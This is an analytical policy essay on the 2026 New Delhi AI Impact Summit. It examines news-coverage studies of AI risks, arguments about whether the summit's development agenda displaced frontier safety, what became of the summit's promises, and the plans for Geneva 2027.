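| Israel | 266 | 4 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 21.4% | 2.6 |
| South Africa | 206 | 3 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 18.4% | 3.1 |

Indian and Israeli outlets devoted a smaller share of articles to socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as lost jobs, inequality and energy use, than outlets in the other four countries did. The differences between the six countries were too large to plausibly be due to chance. In India the largest category was misuse, which covers disinformation, cyberattacks and scams. Misinformation (16.4 per cent), privacy and security (15.9) and discrimination (15.5) were all slightly ahead of system safety.

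Indian and Israeli articles contained fewer harms each, as the last column shows, so they were less likely to count in any given category. This may explain India's low socioeconomic figure. Indian editors worrying less about jobs and inequality would also fit a press that sees AI as an opportunity, but the difference from Australia and Britain largely disappears when the number of harms is taken into account. Dividing the socioeconomic figure by the total for all seven categories, instead of by the number of articles, gives 22 per cent for India, the same as for Australia and close to Britain's 23. Israel is still lowest, at 17. Indian articles may have been shorter, or more likely to stick to one subject.

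The percentages can't settle this. Allaham and colleagues wrote that they lacked the local expertise to interpret the results for individual countries and that doing so would require work with local scholars.

The study's Indian articles also come from just four websites. The Times of India and NDTV supplied 76 per cent of them, so a change of policy at either one could look like a change in the national mood. The sample includes no Indian-language news or paywalled articles.

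The study also leaves out articles that reported only benefits. An outlet that published one article raising concerns and a hundred reporting only benefits would get the same percentages as an outlet that published only the first article. The development frame is largely about benefits, so these percentages can't show how common it was.

### Where loss of control went

The MIT scheme has no separate category for catastrophic risk. Loss of control comes under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with systems that make mistakes or can't explain their decisions. India's 14.8 per cent could therefore be mostly about chatbots getting things wrong. Among the American articles in this category, those from left-leaning outlets tended to be about weak or unreliable systems, while those from right-leaning outlets tended to be about mass harm or extinction.

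Other parts of frontier safety fall under different categories in the scheme. Using AI to develop weapons counts as misuse, alongside plagiarism and fake sexual images. A reckless race between developers counts as a socioeconomic risk. Stuart Russell's interview in New Delhi could have gone in either the socioeconomic or the system-safety category, depending on whether GPT-4o summarised his complaint about the race or his fear of machines taking control.

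It is also hard to check how the model distinguished between the seven categories, because the appendix doesn't include the instructions for them. It instead lists 32 categories from another study by the same researchers.

### Twenty-seven countries

The other study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), counts existential risk separately. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos again used GDELT, GPT-4o and English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, so the two studies are not independent. They downloaded 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries across Asia, Africa, Europe, the Middle East, North America and Oceania. Of these, 4,957 came from India, more than from any country except the United States. Of all the articles, 16,312 reported at least one harm.

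Two of the researchers first sorted 1,060 harms by hand, starting from a list of risks based on government and company policies. The list had no category for existential risk, so they added one and defined it as the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation because of AI. In practice, the category also included loss of control and AI acting against human interests.

Existential risk appeared in 7.24 per cent of the articles that reported a harm. Societal risks, including jobs, deception and elections, appeared in 50.6 per cent. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent, and lowest in Africa. The study gives no separate figure for India, only one for Asia, where India supplied almost half of the downloaded articles.

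The 7 per cent is approximate. GPT-4o found about 36 of the 38 existential harms that the researchers had identified by hand, but it also put about 12 other harms in the category. If it made errors at the same rate throughout, the true share would be nearer 6 per cent. On the other hand, the category leaves out some frontier safety coverage, because articles about AI helping people build biological weapons could go under "content safety" instead.

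The printed instructions also define "existential threats" incorrectly, as unequal access to AI and a lack of fairness and transparency, which is the definition of a different category. The model still found nearly all the existential harms, so either the mistake is only in the printed version or the model used the label rather than the definition.

Allaham and colleagues reported shares only for the six categories in which the model found at least 70 per cent of the hand-sorted cases. The categories they dropped included "ethical risks", which include unequal access to AI (57 per cent found), and the concentration of power and resources in a few companies or governments (27 per cent). Unequal access and concentrated power were two of the main subjects of argument in New Delhi, so even repeating the study with articles from February 2026 would miss much of what the summit was about.

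Existential risk was already a minority subject in AI news well before India set the summit's agenda, including in countries that had attended Bletchley. A low share in the summit coverage would therefore not, on its own, show that the organisers had pushed the subject out.

In a newer study, *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to identify the moral of each story in 12,924 English-language articles about AI published since 2022. They compared India, North America, China and the Middle East, and their title refers to a "cautionary bias" in North American news. A story's moral can be hopeful as well as worried, so this method comes closer to measuring the development frame than a count of harms does. But the study does not compare events, and it is not about the summit.

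### How to count the summit coverage

No systematic count of news coverage seems to exist for the New Delhi summit, or for those at Bletchley and Paris, at least in English. The closest thing is Gupta's analysis of the 793 public events in the New Delhi programme, which shows who organised the sessions but not how journalists covered them. Gupta found that government bodies had helped organise about 40 per cent of the sessions, while multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 per cent.

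To count the coverage, researchers would have to choose a fixed list of outlets before looking at what they had published. The list should include newspapers, broadcasters, business sites and news agencies, and researchers would need paid archives as well as free websites. Relying on automatic collection alone is risky. *MediaGraph* (2026), a study of political coverage in the Indian press, used the public news archive Media Cloud and warns that the archive does not guarantee complete coverage over time and sometimes supplies broken links.

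Language matters at least as much. *MediaGraph* also notes that most Indian news readers use regional sources, which its English-only sample left out. A serious count would need articles in Hindi and several other Indian languages, such as Tamil, Bengali and Malayalam, and coders who can read each one. Machine translation would be cheaper, but *You Are What You Read* (2026), which presents a collection of Hindi political news for research on media bias, warns that translation may lose sensitivity. A model that sorts English articles well would need a separate test in every other language.

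Researchers should search for the summit's name, its venue and their equivalents in each language, and keep every article they find, including those about traffic. Adding "safety" or "risk" to the search would exclude many articles that don't mention frontier AI safety, and researchers need those articles to measure how often reporters left it out. The search would also keep articles that use those words about other subjects. For example, *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns* (Hubenko and Kapoor, 2026) is DW's report on the opening day, and the concerns in its first paragraph are about job security and child safety.

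At least two people would then read each article in a sample, without seeing each other's answers, and record:

- which problem, cause, judgement and remedy it presents, following Entman, and so which frame dominates
- whether it mentions severe harm from frontier AI, and if so whether in the headline, near the top or further down
- who raises that danger, and whether anyone replies
- whether it is mainly about a speech, an official outcome, a business deal or a mishap
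- whether a news agency wrote it

If the readers mostly agreed, a language model could sort the remaining articles, with further checks by hand. Researchers could use the same records to test ThePrint's statement that traffic, crowds and the robot dog were a "tiny part" of its coverage.

### An invented example of wire copy

Reprinted agency stories can badly distort such a count. In an invented example, a search finds 100 web pages about the summit. Sixty are copies of three agency stories, which outlets reprinted 40, 15 and 5 times. The other 40 pages, six of which mention frontier safety, are all different, so there are 43 distinct stories.

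Now suppose that only one of the three agency stories mentions frontier safety. The result depends on which one it is:

| Agency story that mentions frontier safety | Share of pages | Share of distinct stories |
|---|---|---|
| The one with 40 copies | 46 of 100 (46%) | 7 of 43 (16%) |
| The one with 15 copies | 21 of 100 (21%) | 7 of 43 (16%) |
| The one with 5 copies | 11 of 100 (11%) | 7 of 43 (16%) |

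The same number of writers decided to mention the subject in all three rows. The share of pages varies from 11 to 46 per cent only because editors ran some agency stories more often than others.

A study should publish both figures. Even the share of pages is only a rough guide to what people read, because it counts a page with ten readers the same as a page with a million. The two cross-national studies both used lists of news outlets to filter out other kinds of site, but neither describes merging repeated agency stories.

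Real copies are harder to sort than invented ones. Software can match nearly identical text, such as the IANS story about Modi's radio talk that NDTV listed among its own summit coverage. But the byline on Hubenko and Kapoor's DW article also credits AFP, dpa and Reuters, so the article is partly new and partly agency material. Software would miss rewordings such as IANS's report on Phasha's article. Coders should also record each headline separately, even when the text below it is a copy.

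### Comparing New Delhi with Bletchley and Paris

Comparisons between summits currently rest on impressions. AI Now Institute, for example, recalled that the Paris summit's "lasting echoes in the news cycle" were of Macron boasting about French AI companies. That may well be right, but researchers could check it with a count that applies the same questions to the same outlets' coverage of each summit, from perhaps a week before the opening to two weeks after the close. They should compare shares of coverage rather than totals, because the New Delhi event was much larger.

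They would also need to allow for which country hosted each summit. British newspapers had reasons to cover Bletchley that Indian newspapers did not, and the reverse was true in 2026. Following each outlet across all three summits would help separate the effect of hosting from the effect of the agenda.

AI also changed between 2023 and 2026, so the comparison should include each outlet's AI news from weeks without a summit. If frontier safety became rarer in an outlet's summit stories but more common in its other AI stories, the summit's agenda would be a likely reason. If it became rarer in both, the cause would probably be something else. Coding the sessions on each summit's programme in the same way would also show whether reporters gave frontier safety more or less attention than the organisers had.

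## Did the development emphasis displace safety or widen it?

People who attended or studied the summit reached four different conclusions about whether the Indian government was right to give frontier safety less attention. Counting articles could show how often reporters mentioned the subject, but not which conclusion is right. The table sets out the reasoning behind each one.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | What would count against it |
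|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The summits began as a place to deal with severe risks from frontier AI. Only a few governments and companies can reduce those risks, and one meeting can settle only a few things. | Adding subjects and participants makes agreement on frontier safety less likely. | A broad summit that produces firm safety commitments, or narrow talks that fail too |
| Foundation | Countries cooperate on a technology's risks once they use it, gain from it and have people who can test it. Many countries are not there yet. | Spreading access and skills helps safety. | Countries that gain access but take no part in testing, or safety projects that nobody funds |
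| Capture | Companies wanted customers and governments wanted investment and prestige. Nobody could hold either to their promises. | The summit served neither safety nor inclusion. | A promise that costs a company something and that outsiders can check |
| Opportunity | Fear of speculative risks slows adoption, protects large firms and shuts out poorer countries. Each country knows its own needs best. | Governments should promote AI and refuse global governance. | Severe harm that crosses borders and that national rules cannot prevent, or poorer countries gaining from shared rules |

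### Too many subjects for one meeting

Before the summit, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect told Transformer he was "a bit worried" that the broader agenda would dilute what had started at Bletchley. He said a good consultant who saw the seven chakras would advise pushing one thing, or perhaps two. Abhishek Singh, the organiser, rejected the criticism and called the agenda "wide and comprehensive".

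Lucia Velasco, a researcher at Oxford University, told Transformer that breadth could do harm because an AI superpower has little reason to discuss the national security side of AI with a country that doesn't build advanced systems. She and her co-authors had proposed two tracks, a small one for the leading AI countries and companies to address the safety of advanced systems, and a larger one about using AI in the public interest. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, recommended that experts develop solutions in smaller or regional gatherings before taking them to big summits.

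Bologa, writing for CEPA, thought India had won wide support by asking for little. Governments endorsed "commons", playbooks and principles that created no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The history of the summits supports this explanation only partly. Ten countries signed in Seoul, and Singh and colleagues counted 58 in Paris and 92 in New Delhi. Safety faded from the texts as the numbers rose. But 28 countries had signed at Bletchley, nearly three times as many as in Seoul, and that declaration was the most explicit about danger.

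The best objection is that the broad agenda may not have caused the weak result on safety. Officials in Seoul had already added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, yet still obtained the series' most concrete safety promises from companies. By 2026 the American government opposed global rules on AI, so a small, focused meeting might also have failed. AI Safety Connect itself pointed to another cause in *Shared Responsibility*, the notice for its industry evening, which said geopolitical tensions were speeding up races to build frontier and sovereign AI, "often at the expense of AI safety".

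Supporters of the dilution argument can reply that the Seoul summit added two aims to a programme still centred on frontier models, while the New Delhi summit made safety one of seven headings. That distinction is fair, but it shifts the complaint from the summit's breadth to the low priority India gave frontier safety. A broad summit could have given it a higher priority.

Keeping a vague summit going also has some merit. One governance expert told Transformer that if something bad happened around 2029 and everyone agreed they had to act, they would be grateful that a series of meetings was already running.

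### Access as a route to safety

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026, shortly before the summit. Vaishnaw, the minister who later presented the summit's results, wrote in the foreword that for India and the Global South, AI safety "is closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". He wrote that fair access to computing power and data was also essential.

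Vaishnaw also called safety and security "critical priorities", and singled out "if-then" commitments and tests for dangerous capabilities as practical approaches. In an if-then commitment, a company decides in advance which precautions it will take if a model reaches a certain level of ability. He had put his name to much stronger language about frontier safety than his government used in the declaration it published the same month.

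Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who chaired the working group on Safe and Trusted AI, made the fullest case for India's approach in a Carnegie India podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He argued that AI could improve basic health care, schooling and government services across the Global South, and that countries should work out the necessary safeguards as they deploy it. He said that opening with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI" would be the wrong way to frame that conversation.

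He gave no source for the figure, which was probably rhetorical, but how much attention the risk deserves depends on it. Few health ministers should spend much time on a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but a one-in-a-hundred chance would give them a strong reason to ask about it before anything else.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and one of the few people to attend all four summits, defended the broader agenda without playing down the danger. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he compared AI with fossil fuels, which brought cheap fertiliser and transport to some people and pollution to others. He argued that people who stand to gain different things will weigh the risks differently, so a global conversation about risk has to take the benefits seriously. He also listed what governments had not achieved,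 including any assurance that, before release, developers test every model that could help people make cyber, chemical or biological weapons.

Ravindran's second argument is stronger than the one about framing. By June, new models could find and exploit software flaws by themselves. A country with access to such a model can use it to find and repair its own weaknesses before an attacker finds them, but India has to rely on "someone else's frontier model" for this. On this argument, access to frontier models is part of protecting a country against frontier AI, as well as a matter of development.

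Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argued that investment in safety makes lasting development possible in emerging economies. Transformer, though sceptical of the agenda, quoted Niki Iliadis of the non-profit The Future Society, who called the AI safety field's failure to involve the Global South "a flaw". Research ICT Africa wanted safety work to cover harms already common in Africa, such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections.

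Widening the meaning of safety risks letting frontier safety drop out unnoticed. Ravindran, for example, counts job displacement as a safety issue. Under a definition that broad, a government could run an excellent safety programme without ever learning whether the models its citizens use could help someone make a weapon.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, narrowed its scope while the summit broadened its agenda. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on frontier risks. This was partly to complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel. Ravindran, who has since joined that panel, recommended the earlier edition and said he disagreed with much in the new one.

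A supporter of the foundation argument could answer that a government institute that learns to test a farming chatbot will have skilled staff, computers and contacts at AI companies, and can attempt harder tests later. That is plausible, but only if somebody funds the institute.

### Companies and national prestige

A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) published *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. They predicted that the summit would offer a harmless version of democratisation, in which governments would promise wider access to AI and avoid the question of who controls it. The essay described countries across the Global South "advertising their populations as a path to scale for AI companies", and cited India's public payments system, which officials present as an alternative to the big technology companies, although Google Pay and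 Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate it.

They did not want to return to the approach taken at Bletchley either. They thought the formal promises from the earlier summits covered a narrow set of future risks and offered much less on work, competition and children's safety. They also thought voluntary promises could give an illusion of progress while companies carried on as before.

Afterwards, Alanoca and Okolo similarly saw a clear shift from governance and safety to promoting national AI companies, while people working on ethics and safety gathered at side events. They argued that executives could say what they liked because campaigners were absent from the main discussions. Altman, for example, played down AI's use of electricity by saying that it "also takes a lot of energy to train a human".

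Amnesty International called AI summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at securing binding protection for rights. In 2024 its researchers found that an automated system in the state of Telangana excluded thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. Telangana's technology minister said in New Delhi that the state was writing its own safety standards.

Hickok and colleagues, in an article that the Global Network Initiative also published, blamed the way governments run the summit series. The series has no secretariat, no open process for choosing hosts and no system for checking whether participants kept the promises they made at the previous summit. Campaigners can speak on panels but rarely help set the agenda. A new host can therefore change the focus every year, and a company that breaks its promises faces no formal consequence.

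Still, some of the summit's work was useful to people outside industry. Singh and colleagues describe the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects with details of what each one needed to succeed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms and being tested in Africa. Carnegie India helped to build the collection, so its praise is not independent. Ravindran also pointed out that his working group included no companies, only countries and international organisations.

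But companies do not need a seat if governments ask little of them. Ravindran said the organisers had kept the companies' commitments "lightweight" and that two firms, which he did not name, still refused to sign. The critics are persuasive about accountability, but they go too far in concluding that the summit did nothing for inclusion, unless inclusion means only a share in decisions.

### The American case for opportunity

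Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, welcomed the change that the other critics regretted. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he approved of the summit series moving from safety to action and then to impact, but doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic". He complained that the UN's dialogue on AI governance and similar forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

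He mainly compared AI with nuclear power, which he said people had abandoned for decades although it could have brought abundance. He argued that policies built around safety and "speculative risks" protect established companies, isolate developing countries and lead to central control, which makes tyranny more likely. He concluded that AI governance "must be local" and that the United States totally rejected global governance. But he supported rules for particular industries and uses, and American laws to protect children, workers and intellectual property.

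Kratsios also promoted American AI to developing countries. He announced finance from several American agencies and a new World Bank fund to help them buy it, a scheme to include their own companies in the package, and a technical branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme. He boasted that America's four largest AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. Urging other countries to buy from the biggest firms sits awkwardly with his warning that safety rules entrench them.

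The hardest problem for his argument is that some harms cross borders. If a model built in California helps someone release a pathogen, Indian law can do little about it afterwards, and the Indian government may have had no say in how the company tested the model. These risks are also less speculative than Kratsios suggested. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

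A defender of Kratsios could say that national governments and companies can run such tests themselves and share what they learn voluntarily. American conduct is consistent with this. The United States signed the non-binding declaration, Kratsios announced a project on standards for AI agents, and in October Trump signed a voluntary safety pact with American technology companies. A government can therefore refuse global governance without refusing all safety work. But voluntary testing would serve countries without frontier companies less well, because they would have to trust tests that others design and run.

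The claim that international safety talks isolate poorer countries is also doubtful. The UN dialogue that Kratsios criticised drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Geneva in July, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), a Swiss agency report. Attendance does not prove that anyone gained from the event, but developing countries evidently did not see it as a threat to avoid.

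### What happened to the promises

The four arguments imply different outcomes after the summit. Projects such as the Trusted AI Commons should attract money and users if the foundation argument is right, but fade once the publicity is over if the capture argument is right. The most detailed public account of progress is Ravindran's, from June.

| Promise | Support | What is known since February |
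|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of safety tools and tests | Mentioned in the declaration | Not launched by June, and without enough money to develop new tools |
| Guidance note on AI governance | 22 countries | A list of issues for national policies to address, with no requirements |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | 13 companies | Two other companies declined, and no system exists for checking compliance |
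| Global AI Impact Commons | Mentioned in the declaration | Holds several case studies, but needs stable funding and a permanent home |

The Trusted AI Commons matters most to the dispute because it was the summit's main official contribution to safety testing. Ravindran said Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had all supported the idea, and that the OECD would help publicise the contents. The organisers had begun gathering material, and he hoped research money would follow once people saw the gaps. For now, the Commons would collect other people's tests rather than produce its own. This only weakly supports the foundation argument, since the 92 countries that endorsed a declaration mentioning the project did not together give it enough money to develop its own tests.

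The guidance note was also more modest than the "global governance framework" planned before the summit. Ravindran said of the note, "This is not a framework," and explained that almost none of its supporters would have endorsed anything prescriptive.

There seems to be no public record of which signatories to the companies' commitments have published the promised findings on how people use AI. Even a full set of reports would not necessarily show that the commitment to publish had changed the companies' behaviour. Anthropic, for example, was already publishing such data before the summit.

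Companies' promises in Seoul had a clearer follow-up. Sixteen firms agreed there to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. Anyone can read and compare these policies, although publishing one does not guarantee that a company follows it. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, so work on the Seoul promises continued after the Paris summit had focused on other subjects.

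In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed an earlier set of promises and recommended that companies disclose how they meet each one, in a form others can verify. The companies could still do this for the New Delhi commitments. If they did, the commitments would count against the capture argument on inclusion, but not on frontier safety, which neither commitment covers.

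Outside the official outcomes, people in New Delhi discussed safety testing in some depth. Brookings reported sessions on how to test new abilities when models already do so well on existing tests that their scores provide little information. Participants thought it would be more manageable to start by testing whether models perform known tasks reliably. An OECD panel discussed a second version of the reporting system for the G7's voluntary code for AI developers. Asianet Newsable reported that companies discussed their approaches to safety at AI Safety Connect's full-day meeting, where others demonstrated tools for evaluating models and assessing risk.

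These discussions are evidence that the summit did not displace safety entirely. They give weaker support to the foundation argument, because much of this work came from organisations that already specialised in safety or governance.

### Did the summit neglect safety, or did the press?

The complaint that the summit neglected safety and the complaint that the press did need different evidence, though people often treat them as the same. Journalists can accurately report that a summit ignored a danger without ignoring it themselves. Judging the summit requires examining its programme, texts, promises and budgets, while judging the press requires comparing the coverage with what actually happened.

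Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, who presented the podcast with Ravindran, blamed some of the Western media for the idea that India had moved away from safety. Ravindran agreed, saying "The press likes to say things." He estimated that more than 60 per cent of events and discussions had dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". The podcast's written summary replaces "access" with "trust". A session on cheaper computing would count under Ravindran's version but probably not under the summary's. Neither version includes a count, though a researcher could make one from the programme's 793 public events.

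The idea that India had moved on from safety came from Indian sources as well as the Western press. Carnegie India's essays, which Nidhi Singh co-wrote and introduced, say that by New Delhi the emphasis "had shifted decisively toward diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes". In a booklet, the Indian government praised the summit for going beyond "abstract fears". Ravindran himself said in the podcast that focusing only on safety might have been counterproductive. Reporters who wrote that India had given frontier risk less attention were passing on the host's message, and the declaration supported their account.

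General news outlets mostly left the sessions on testing to news agencies and trade magazines, so their readers had little chance to learn that the subject was still a minor part of the programme. Vaishnaw's foreword had called safety a critical priority, so reporters had an obvious reason to ask him at his closing press conference why the declaration would not mention it. Some coverage, such as Fortune's description of the companies' promises, overstated how much the official results dealt with safety.

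On this evidence, the official summit neglected frontier safety, but people around it still addressed the subject. The press was broadly right about the official summit but missed much of what happened around it.

### Plans for Geneva

Swissinfo (2026) reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit and said Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028. The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

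*Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities for the summit: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" is back, but it describes how people use AI rather than how companies build and test frontier models.

Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, said in July that Switzerland wanted to emphasise the participation of developing countries. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. Switzerland has started preparing for the 2027 Geneva summit with a series of "Road to Geneva" events. One in Lausanne dealt with sovereignty, security and governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

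People on different sides of the dispute want different things from the Swiss. Ravindran hopes they will keep the focus on the Global South and find more money to carry out what governments agree. Hickok and colleagues want a system for tracking promises and a real say for campaigners. Alanoca and Okolo worry that visas and the cost of visiting Geneva will keep out people from poorer countries.

One of the Carnegie India essays proposes a research body like CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, to independently check AI models. Testing is expensive, and mostly large companies and a few government institutes can do it. A shared laboratory would fit both the dilution and the foundation arguments, because it could test for severe risks and let countries without frontier companies take part. Kratsios would probably object if the laboratory had any power over American firms.

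The Swiss government has not announced such a plan, but it has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. The summit is expected to cost nearly six million Swiss francs, and the government says sponsors must have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Neither of the two priorities mentions frontier AI, but officials say they have left room in the plan to respond to changes in the field.
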